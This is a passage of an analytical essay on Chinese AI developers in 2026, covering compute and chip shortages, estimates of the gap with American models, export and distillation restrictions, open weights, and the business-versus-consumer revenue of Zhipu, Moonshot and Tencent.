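GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much. Epoch AI labels all the figures except Kimi's as speculative. The figures cover single models, not all the computing power a company owns.

The same table is also the best evidence for Lin's more hopeful argument. He asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and said that rich laboratories sometimes waste processors on models that turn out to be useless. They have little incentive to make their algorithms and hardware work well together, as poor laboratories must. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 2.3 points lower than Grok 4, with less than a hundredth of the computation. It came out four months later, so its developers had more time to learn from others,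 but that can hardly explain the whole difference in computation. The optimizer and sparse design that Yang Zhilin presented account for some of Moonshot's savings.

But scarcity gives only a temporary advantage if the results are public. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek describe many of their methods in technical reports, and an American company can adopt a method that halves the cost of training and use it on ten times as many processors. Rich companies also have more reason to economize than Lin suggested. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people saves a lot of money by making each answer slightly cheaper.

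### Chips, and designing them together with models

China's shortage is partly due to American export rules, which bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best processors, including the Blackwell and Rubin series. Liu reports that President Trump had approved sales of the older H200, but that Beijing was wary of letting companies buy too many because it also wanted them to support Chinese chipmakers. Those chipmakers couldn't make up the shortfall, and Paul Triolo told Liu that developers "can't get the volume".

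Yao identified the underlying problem as lithography, printing a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip and reduce the energy each calculation takes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories can make fairly small features with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so fewer chips work. Yao also mentioned software. Most AI programs rely on Nvidia's tools, so a developer that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code. But he thought China had strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure.

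Lin saw an opportunity in designing chips and models together, and said he had missed an earlier chance to do it. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team asked him whether large models would still be Transformers in three years, and whether they would still be multimodal, because a new chip took that long to produce. Lin answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Neither side understood the other's explanations, and nothing came of the discussion. In January 2026, models were still Transformers and Lin was still at Alibaba, though he left two months later. He regretted not having pushed harder.

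Designing a model and a chip together could reduce the need for fast memory. To write each new token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters and its record of the conversation from memory. If that comes to 40 gigabytes and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, it can write at most 50 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates. If the model were designed so that the chip had to read only 20 gigabytes per token, the limit would be 100. A chip designer who knew that such a model was coming could spend less on memory speed and more on calculation, or use an older manufacturing process and still get acceptable results. But the field could change direction during those three years, leaving the company with a chip designed for outdated models.

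Existing Chinese chips could ease Lin's shortage sooner than a joint design could. Running a finished model is easier to move to new chips than training is, so a company could serve its customers on Huawei's chips and keep its Nvidia chips for research.

### Safe problems and risky ones

Yao considered people a more important constraint than chips. He said China had many talented researchers who would enthusiastically take up anything someone had shown to be possible. Pretraining was hard, but because others had proved it worked, a Chinese team could expect to master it within months. But nobody knew how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning, or whether either was possible. He thought too few people in China would take on such problems, and blamed the economy, the business environment and the culture.

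He said the differences between American laboratories might be larger than the difference between the United States and China. He attributed some of the gap to OpenAI's earlier start, since it had begun this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023.

Lin described the same caution among investors. He said wealthy Americans had put money into early electric cars that had leaking roofs and killed people. He believed wealthy Chinese people would have chosen something safer. He saw this changing in his own team, where he thought the youngest members were the most daring.

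A shortage of computing power can produce the same behavior without any difference in culture. If each risky project has a 10 percent chance of success, a laboratory with enough computing power for 20 of them has about an 88 percent chance that at least one will work, while a laboratory with enough for two has a 19 percent chance. The second laboratory has good reason to use its processors on something proven, and its researchers might take more risks if they had more processors. If the shortage is the main reason for their caution, better access to chips would do more to change it than any change in attitudes.

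The complaint doesn't fit the speakers' careers very well. Tang stopped his laboratory's successful research in 2019 and moved almost everyone to large models, years before ChatGPT. Yang's company, Moonshot, built its flagship K3 around an attention method it had tested only at a fairly small size. But Moonshot took this risk to build a better Transformer, trained in the usual way, so it isn't evidence against Yao's point about new paradigms. He wanted more people to work on problems that might have no solution.

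### How wide was the gap in 2026?

Researchers measure the gap either in time or as a difference in scores. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing center, estimate how many months Chinese or open models are behind. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and Bloomberg's research arm use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Bloomberg's figures, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) also uses percentages. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated Epoch AI's estimate for open models in May.

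| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | about 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | open and closed models | 4 months on average |
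| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Chinese and American models | about 3% |

These figures don't form a single trend, because open models and Chinese models are different categories. Qwen3-Max was Chinese but closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was open but American. Edwards and Emberson's four-month figure for open models therefore can't show that the Chinese gap had fallen from seven months.

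Percentages are the hardest to interpret. Stanford's previous edition based its comparison on Arena, a site that rates models by having people choose between two anonymous answers. If the 2.7 percent is also a difference in Arena ratings, it is about 40 points, since the best models are rated around 1,500. A model with a 40-point lead wins about 56 percent of votes. On an ordinary test, a small percentage difference in scores can mean a larger one in failures. If an American model scores 80 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 6 percent lower, the Chinese model gets 75.2 and fails 24 percent more often.

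A gap measured in months is easier to understand, but it depends on when American companies release their models. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking in July, and Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June. If K3 was better than the best model of May but worse than the best model of June, it was only weeks behind. That helps to explain why the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* could report a gap of a couple of weeks. But K3 might have been barely better than Opus 4.8 and much worse than Fable 5, and the gap in weeks would be the same as if it had nearly matched Fable 5.

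Mowshowitz estimated that K3 as a whole was at least four months behind the American labs, and his best guess was six. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks, all published by Moonshot. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It also beat all three in Arena's test of front-end coding, but a preference for its web pages doesn't rule out weaker results elsewhere. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the latest American models at cyberattacks.

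CAISI's estimate of eight months is based on a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) notes that CAISI considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. A commenter on enraged_camel's forum post *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* objects that the estimate seems to leave out GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. If either was better than V4 Pro, the best Chinese models were less than eight months behind.

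### Was Tang right that the gap was widening?

Tang was probably wrong about the first half of 2026 if the gap is measured in months. The British AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag fell from between six and ten months in early 2025 to between four and seven, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure was down from 9 percent in May and from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Edwards and Emberson, however, found that the gap had widened slightly from three months in October 2025, which is in line with Tang's view.

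He has a better case if the measure is capability. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Qwen3-Max 145.3, a gap of nearly 9 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and at that rate 9 points take about seven and a half months. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, the gap since January 2026 has averaged 8 points but the lag only four months, which would be a rate of 24 points a year. The leaders were apparently improving faster, so a follower could be fewer months behind and still nearly as far behind in capability.

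Mowshowitz made the same point, writing that the months were "denser now". For example, if METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks less than a third as long.

These figures are too uncertain to establish whether Tang is right. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a spread equal to almost a year of progress at the older rate, and the two comparisons cover different groups of models. The figures do show that a shorter lag doesn't prove Tang wrong. All of these measures also leave out unreleased models, which outsiders can't see.

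Rankings are no better as a guide to distance, because they show a model's position but not how far it is behind the leaders. K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index the day after its launch, according to scaling01, though another account has it fourth.

### The restrictions of late 2026

Chinese developers had partly made up for their shortage of chips with American resources. Michael Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists three: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centers abroad, and the output of American models. Training another model on that output is called distillation, and it costs much less than discovering the same behavior through reinforcement learning. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated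 methods of distilling American models.

In November, Washington restricted access to overseas data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures were delaying major releases, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

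Slower releases increase the lag even if each new model is as good as it would otherwise have been. When a company releases a model every six months, its latest one is three months old on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the average age rises to six months, so a company that had been six months behind would be nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end of the expected lag, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine.

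These events support Lin's reasons for caution more than Yao's optimism. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so some of the progress that made China look close in July depended on American companies staying ahead and leaving access open. The restrictions may push Chinese companies towards Huawei and the joint design that Lin wanted, but a new chip takes years to develop. Lin's three-to-five-year period runs until at least January 2029, which leaves time for one attempt at such a chip.

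### Which models are still open?

The four companies differ in how much they release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at its launch, and Zhipu has released its main models too. The German broadcaster DW reports that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 both have MIT licenses, which allow anyone to use, change and sell a model provided they keep the copyright notice. Epoch AI classed the weights of Zhipu's earlier GLM-4.6 as unrestricted but those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as "restricted use", so if DW is right, Moonshot has loosened its terms. Even these models are only partly open, because their developers don't publish the training data.

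Alibaba was already keeping its strongest models closed when Lin spoke. Customers could use Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba's service, and Tech Newsday's *Alibaba unveils new contender in AI language model* (2026) describes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, released later in January, as proprietary. Lin's stories about students and phone makers explain why the company published small and medium models, which it gave up little by sharing. Alibaba could keep its flagship closed and still honour its chief executive's promise to keep to its open-source strategy. Eddie Wu made that promise after Lin resigned, in a 5 March email to staff quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*.

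Tencent has published some of its models, such as HunyuanWorld, but Yao doesn't say in the panel transcripts whether the company would release its best language models.

The Chinese government publicly supports openness. Xi Jinping called for more open-source development in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July, and DW reports that state media presented China as a country that doesn't pursue technological blockades. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the same DigiChina forum as Arcesati, found Xi's commitment notable because people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep giving their models away. One reason for the doubt was that each larger model needs more revenue to pay for it.

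A formal ban on exporting weights would be a sharp change from that position. But Beijing has shown it will intervene when AI technology moves abroad, as it did when it reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent company that started in China. A ban could only affect future models, because people around the world already have copies of K3 and GLM-5.2.

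## Selling to consumers and selling to businesses

Larger models need more revenue, and Yao Shunyu thought consumers and businesses would pay for them very differently. When Li Guangmi asked how AI companies were starting to specialise, Yao distinguished selling to consumers ("To C" in Chinese business shorthand) from selling to businesses ("To B"), with ChatGPT and Claude Code as his respective examples. He said ChatGPT felt much the same as it had a year earlier. It might have become better at Galois theory, a branch of abstract algebra, but few people ask about that, and most users in China treated a chatbot as an improved search engine. In programming, a better model got more work done, and businesses would pay for that.

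In Geopolitechs' version, he adds that a consumer product's number of daily users often doesn't rise as the model gets smarter, and sometimes falls. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that smarter models tend to think for longer, and people with simple requests, such as for a recipe, don't want to wait.

### Ten tasks a day

Yao asked the audience to imagine someone who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. In ChinaTalk's version, a strong model gets eight or nine of them right and a weaker one gets five or six. In Geopolitechs's, the numbers are nine and five. The strong model costs $200 a month and the weaker one $20 or $50. Yao's main point was that the user doesn't know which of the weaker model's answers are wrong, so they have to spend time checking.

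Suppose this person works 2,000 hours a year, so an hour of their time costs $100, and each task takes them 48 minutes by hand. The strong model gets 8.5 tasks right on average, and the weak one gets 5.5. The person checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones.

| Time to check one answer | No AI | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 h | 5 h 16 min | 2 h 52 min |
| 30 minutes | 8 h | 8 h 36 min | 6 h 12 min |

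In both rows the strong model saves 2 hours and 24 minutes a day compared with the weak one. That is worth $240 a day, or about $5,000 over 21 working days, for an extra $150 to $180 in subscription fees. The strong model would still be the better buy if redoing a failed task took only two minutes.

In the second row, where an answer takes half an hour to check, the weak model is worse than having no AI at all, although it gets more than half the tasks right. Checking takes just as long with the strong model, because a user who expects one or two mistakes in ten still has to check every answer. The strong model saves checking time only once it is reliable enough for the user to skip some checks.

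The difference in quality between a strong model and a weak one matters little to most consumers. If the strong model answers 97 percent of everyday questions well and the weak one 95 percent, someone who asks five questions a day gets about three more good answers a month. Hardly anyone would pay $180 for that.

### When the cheaper model wins

Yao's example depends on the employee being highly paid. If the employee's time is worth $5 an hour instead of $100, the strong model pays for itself only when a failed task takes more than about half an hour to redo. This may partly explain why American customers were more willing than Chinese ones to buy the best model.

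A cheap model can also beat a strong one when software checks the work. If a program's tests catch every mistake, the weak model can try each task three times and get about 91 percent right, assuming the attempts are independent, compared with 85 percent for the strong model in one attempt. METR's results suggest that the real gain would be smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks.

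Large volumes of simple work also favor the cheap model. Suppose a company sorts a million customer messages, and the strong model gets 99 percent right while the cheap one gets 97 percent. The cheap model makes 20,000 more mistakes. If each mistake costs ten cents to fix, that comes to $2,000. If the strong model costs half a cent more per message, using it adds $5,000 to the bill.

### What customers paid for in 2026

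Zhipu's prices are a good test of Yao's claim because the company sells mainly to developers and businesses, who use its models through an API and pay by the token. 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, reports that the average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, while use grew more than fortyfold. Zhipu's cost of producing a token fell by about 80 percent.

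Better models may not explain the whole price rise, since a shortage of processors also lets sellers charge more. But customers who thought a weaker model was good enough could have bought one, so the figures support Yao.

On Zhipu's results call in August, its chairman, Liu Debing, said he expected the price of any given level of intelligence to keep falling, according to Yicai. He thought developers would still have room to charge more for models that made new tasks possible or succeeded at them much more often. If he is right, a developer earns extra while it is ahead and loses that income as others catch up. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, made a similar point about face recognition in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He said that once those systems were 97 or 98 percent accurate, further improvement hardly mattered and suppliers competed on price. He thought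 large models were not yet at that stage.

Tencent's latest models are evidence on the other side. In November it released Hy4, its strongest model, and then a much smaller one called Hy4 flash. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that on Tencent's internal test a task costs one-twentieth as much with Hy4 flash as with Hy4, and one-thirteenth as much as with the earlier Hy4 preview, which Hy4 flash slightly outperforms. On its first day in WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office work, Hy4 flash got ten times as much use as the preview did on its first day.

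Many people doing real work therefore chose a cheap model. But if the cost of a call fell as much as the cost of a task, ten times the use at a thirteenth of the cost comes to only about three-quarters of the spending. So a cheap model can be used more than an expensive one and still bring in less money.

Customers also care about the cost of a finished task, which can rise even when the price per token falls. Moonshot cut the output price of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 100 to 68 yuan per million tokens, but a task that used 47 percent more output tokens than before would cost about the same. 钛媒体's *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* describes complaints that K3.1 Pro used up subscribers' allowances too quickly, including one from a developer who recorded 42,000 tokens after typing only "hello". Two days after the launch, Moonshot apologized, compensated subscribers and changed the settings to reduce unnecessary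 work.

### Yao's plan for Tencent

Yao said Tencent's strength was in consumer products, where better answers often depended more on additional context than on a better model. His example was the question "What should I eat today?" A model that knows nothing about the user can only list popular dishes. It could answer much more usefully if it knew that the day was cold, which neighborhood the user was in, what the user's spouse liked and what the two had talked about last week. Tencent owns WeChat, where many of those conversations take place, and Yao suggested that users could forward their chat history to Yuanbao, the company's chatbot.

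He went further in June, in the conversation with Dowson Tong that 半月谈 transcribed. He said that as models became better at turning complicated input into output, a company's competitive advantage often depended on whether it had the original input. He also said that an agent can't order a meal without a tool for ordering one. WeChat has an advantage here as well, because it contains shops and "mini-programs", small apps that run inside it.

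Yao doesn't discuss privacy in either version of his panel answer, though his example raises the issue. A user who forwards a chat can't consent for the other people in it. The spouse in his example might not mind a chatbot knowing about a dislike of mushrooms, but the same chat could mention an illness or a debt. Forwarding at least lets the user choose what to share. An assistant that searched every conversation by itself would be more convenient but much more intrusive.

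Tencent can delete text that the model only reads to answer one question, but if Tencent trains on the text, the information can affect weights that all users share and is much harder to remove. Yang Qiang suggested on the panel that general models could work with small local ones in fields where data has to stay private. As a working example, Zhang Peng said in his interview that Zhipu's models run directly on some Samsung phones, so users can search their chats and pictures without uploading them.

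For business products, Yao wanted Tencent to "serve ourselves well first". A start-up has to buy examples of programming work from a few data suppliers, who hire engineers to write them, but a company with 100,000 employees can record how its own staff write and repair software. If 10,000 engineers each finished one testable change a day, in one day Tencent would collect as many examples as Zhipu had programming environments for training GLM-5. Tencent would still have to turn each change into a task that a model could attempt and a computer could check.

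Tencent's engineers use Tencent's tools, so a model trained on this data might be less useful at a bank or a factory. Employees may also dislike having their work recorded, especially if they suspect the company will use the recordings to judge or replace them.

### Tencent's results

Businesses and developers took up Tencent's models quickly in 2026. 羊城晚报's *AI moves beyond chatbots into real-world applications at WAIC* (2026) reports that within a week of its launch, Hy3, Tencent's rebuilt version of Hunyuan, was used more than 68 times as much as Hy2. It also ranked first for use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That increase is less impressive if few people had used Hy2, and OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens rather than money. Still, it was a clear recovery for a company that Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026) described in April as a step behind its rivals.

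WorkBuddy grew even faster. According to Tencent's third-quarter results, it had more than 10 million daily users, who used over 100 trillion tokens a day. That is about 10 million tokens per user, far more than anyone could read, so agents working through long tasks must use most of them. Tencent believes no other AI product in China uses as many tokens.

The consumer plan is at an earlier stage. Tencent is running a limited test of an assistant called Xiaowei in WeChat and is connecting it to mini-programs and shops. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) gives the first published figure for Xiaowei's use, 30 million daily users. That is a large audience for a test, but only about 2 percent of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly accounts. The figure indicates Tencent's reach but doesn't show whether context from WeChat made the assistant's answers better, as Yao predicted it would.

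Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell by 6 percent to 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026) reports that without the new AI products, profit would have risen by 8 percent to 83.3 billion. If both figures use the same definition of profit, those products cost Tencent about 15 billion yuan, or more than $2 billion, in three months. Tencent is recovering some of that money through cloud services, where revenue rose by 35 percent, partly because of WorkBuddy. It can afford to wait for the rest because it still earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments.

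### Who builds the product?

Yao also distinguished companies that build both the model and the product from those that build only one. He thought building both still worked best for consumers. ChatGPT and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao both improve because the same company adjusts the model and the app together. In business markets, he saw model-building and product-building separating. Few product companies can afford to pretrain a strong model, and a strong model needs a lot of software around it before it is useful in a particular job. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying that better deployment could bring 10 or even 100 times the return with no improvement in the model.

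Lin Junyang disagreed. He said that the model was the agent and the agent was the product, so building a foundation model was essentially building a product. If a model company's agent fails at something, the company can retrain the model, while a company that builds on someone else's model can only work around the fault. Lin expected the ability to retrain to matter most for rare problems that no product designer had thought of. He allowed that outside companies might still succeed if they were exceptionally good at building applications.

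Tang Jie saw a contradiction in the outsiders' position. He argued that if an application solves a valuable problem with a few calls to a model, the model's developer will build the same feature, but if the problem isn't valuable, there is no business in solving it. He recalled that many early agents had disappeared once a well-written prompt could do the same work. He thought an application company might have a six-month head start, and that its survival depended on what it did next.

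The economics favor the model's developer. Suppose an independent company charges $50 a month for an application and pays the developer $30 of that for tokens. At a 25 percent margin, the developer spends $22.50 to supply the tokens and keeps $7.50. If it copies the application and sells it for $40, it keeps $17.50 after the cost of the tokens. The independent company would keep only $10 at that price, half of what it kept before.

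But an independent company can change suppliers or run an open-weight model itself. Gordon reports that users discovered Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that a co-founder later admitted the company should have mentioned this from the start. Cursor began as an application on top of other companies' models, which fits Yao's separation of model and application, but its later decision to control the model as well fits Lin's argument.

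Alibaba's reorganization in March also followed Lin's logic, although he left the company that month. It combined five units into the Alibaba Token Hub, including the Qwen team and Wukong, which sells AI to companies. Eddie Wu, who runs the hub, said its mission was to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". Alibaba's costs are high too. Gordon puts its capital spending in 2025 at 123 billion yuan and says this contributed to a 66 percent fall in net income.

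### What became of Manus

Yao and Lin both used the example of Manus. Its agent carried out tasks on a computer using other companies' models, such as Claude. Manus started in China, then moved its legal home to Singapore, and Meta bought it in late 2025 for about $2 billion.

The price supports Yao, since it means a company could create a lot of value without training a leading model. The sale also fits Tang's warning, though Meta bought the application instead of copying it. The Chinese government, rather than competition, decided what happened next. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that Beijing had banned two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), the government blocked the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.

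None of the speakers predicted this risk when they discussed agents. Selling to an American company had looked like a good option for a Chinese founder who couldn't compete with the model companies. After April, founders and investors had to assume that Beijing might forbid such a sale, even if the company had moved abroad.

### Zhipu's bet on coding

Tang told the panel why Zhipu stopped competing in chatbots. The company was one of the first in China to build one, in 2023. By the time it launched, in August or September, there were about a dozen others, and none attracted as many users as expected. Zhipu had predicted that chat would replace search, but Google put AI into its own search engine and kept its users. Then DeepSeek's success convinced Tang that the competition in chatbots was over. After intense arguments at the beginning of 2025, Zhipu put its effort into coding.

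The bet changed Zhipu's main source of revenue within 18 months. In the first half of 2025, the company earned 85 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, it earned 86.5 percent from its API and related services.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| Revenue from the API and related services | 29 million yuan | 825 million yuan |
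| Gross margin on those services | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |

AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to coding, where agents use many tokens, so Tang was right about where demand would come from.

Zhipu has yet to show that it will make a profit. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of the year, more than twice its revenue. Growth then sped up, and in August management put annual recurring revenue at $1.6 billion. AIX财经 explains that this is August's revenue multiplied by 12, so Zhipu took in roughly 900 million yuan that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Six months at that level would bring in about 5.4 billion yuan, which at a 25 percent margin would leave about 1.3 billion for research, well short of what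 Zhipu spent in the first half. To break even, it would need a better margin, more growth or cheaper research.

李 reports that Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion in July by selling new shares, enough to cover its losses for more than six years at the first-half rate. The money is unlikely to last that long, since Zhipu raised it to train larger models and buy more computing power.

Its dependence on large customers is another risk. Daily calls from the ten biggest users grew 98-fold, more than twice as fast as overall use of the platform. Zhang Peng said nine of China's ten largest internet companies were customers, and several of them build their own models.

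### Moonshot's move away from consumers

Moonshot made a similar change without announcing a bet. Its Kimi chatbot was once among the most popular in China, but by July companies using Moonshot's API supplied 70 percent of its revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) reports that annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March and $300 million in mid-June. It rose above $1 billion in August, after the release of K3, and Moonshot aimed to reach $2 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026).

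As one would expect from Yao's division, having a strong model that businesses paid for was worth more than being well known. A much stronger model roughly tripled Moonshot's revenue in two months, and the company had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough processors. DeepSeek, though famous, earned only about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of the year.

However, 晚点LatePost points out that the "ARR" in these revenue figures can mean either annual recurring revenue, which usually comes from stable subscriptions, or annual run rate, which scales recent income of any kind up to a full year. API customers don't have to buy as much the next month. If August was unusually good because K3 was new, revenue for the full year will be much lower than the headline figure. Moonshot was still private when these reports appeared, and the reports don't give its profit or loss.

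Open weights make Moonshot's income harder to protect, because other companies can host K3 and charge for it. Moonshot's license therefore requires a separate agreement with any company that earns more than $20 million from hosting K3 within 12 months. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30 percent of their revenue from hosting K3. The model became available on Amazon's platform in September under a revenue-sharing agreement, according to 光锥智能's *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026).

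### Selling inside China

Yao thought it was very difficult to sell AI to businesses inside China. He said American companies were more willing to pay for software, which was why many Chinese teams went abroad. American API companies had told Lin that their coding customers used enormous numbers of tokens, and he hadn't yet seen similar demand in China.

Demand in China soon caught up. The National Data Administration put the country's total use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. By November, WorkBuddy alone was using more than 100 trillion. Whether customers will pay is less certain, because Tencent's new AI products cost much more than they earned.

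The revenue figures partly support Yao. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, earned 70 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*, the number of Moonshot's paying users overseas grew by 400 percent, though a growth rate doesn't show how much of its revenue came from them. Zhipu has many Chinese internet companies as customers, so selling at home is possible, at least to companies with many programmers and a clear use for the product. Selling to an ordinary manufacturer is harder, because somebody first has to work out what the model should do there.

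Yang Qiang thought Chinese companies could learn how to do this from Palantir, an American company that adapts data software to large organizations. Palantir sends "forward-deployed engineers" to work alongside the customer and build an "ontology", a map of the business that records, for example, which machines make which parts and which orders need them. General software can then work with the customer's data without starting from scratch. Yang compared this to transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one problem to another. He expected Chinese AI companies to develop their own version, and Moonshot started one in September with five companies that install business software.

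The method fits Yao's belief in the value of better deployment, but it is expensive because each new customer needs engineers, while an API can serve another thousand customers with more processors. Zhipu has tried something similar. Its installations on customers' own computers had a gross margin of nearly 60 percent in the first half of 2025, far higher than its API's. A year later, revenue from them had fallen by a fifth and the margin had dropped to about 38 percent. Moonshot avoids some of the cost because its five partners can supply many of the engineers, but they will also want a share of what the customer pays.
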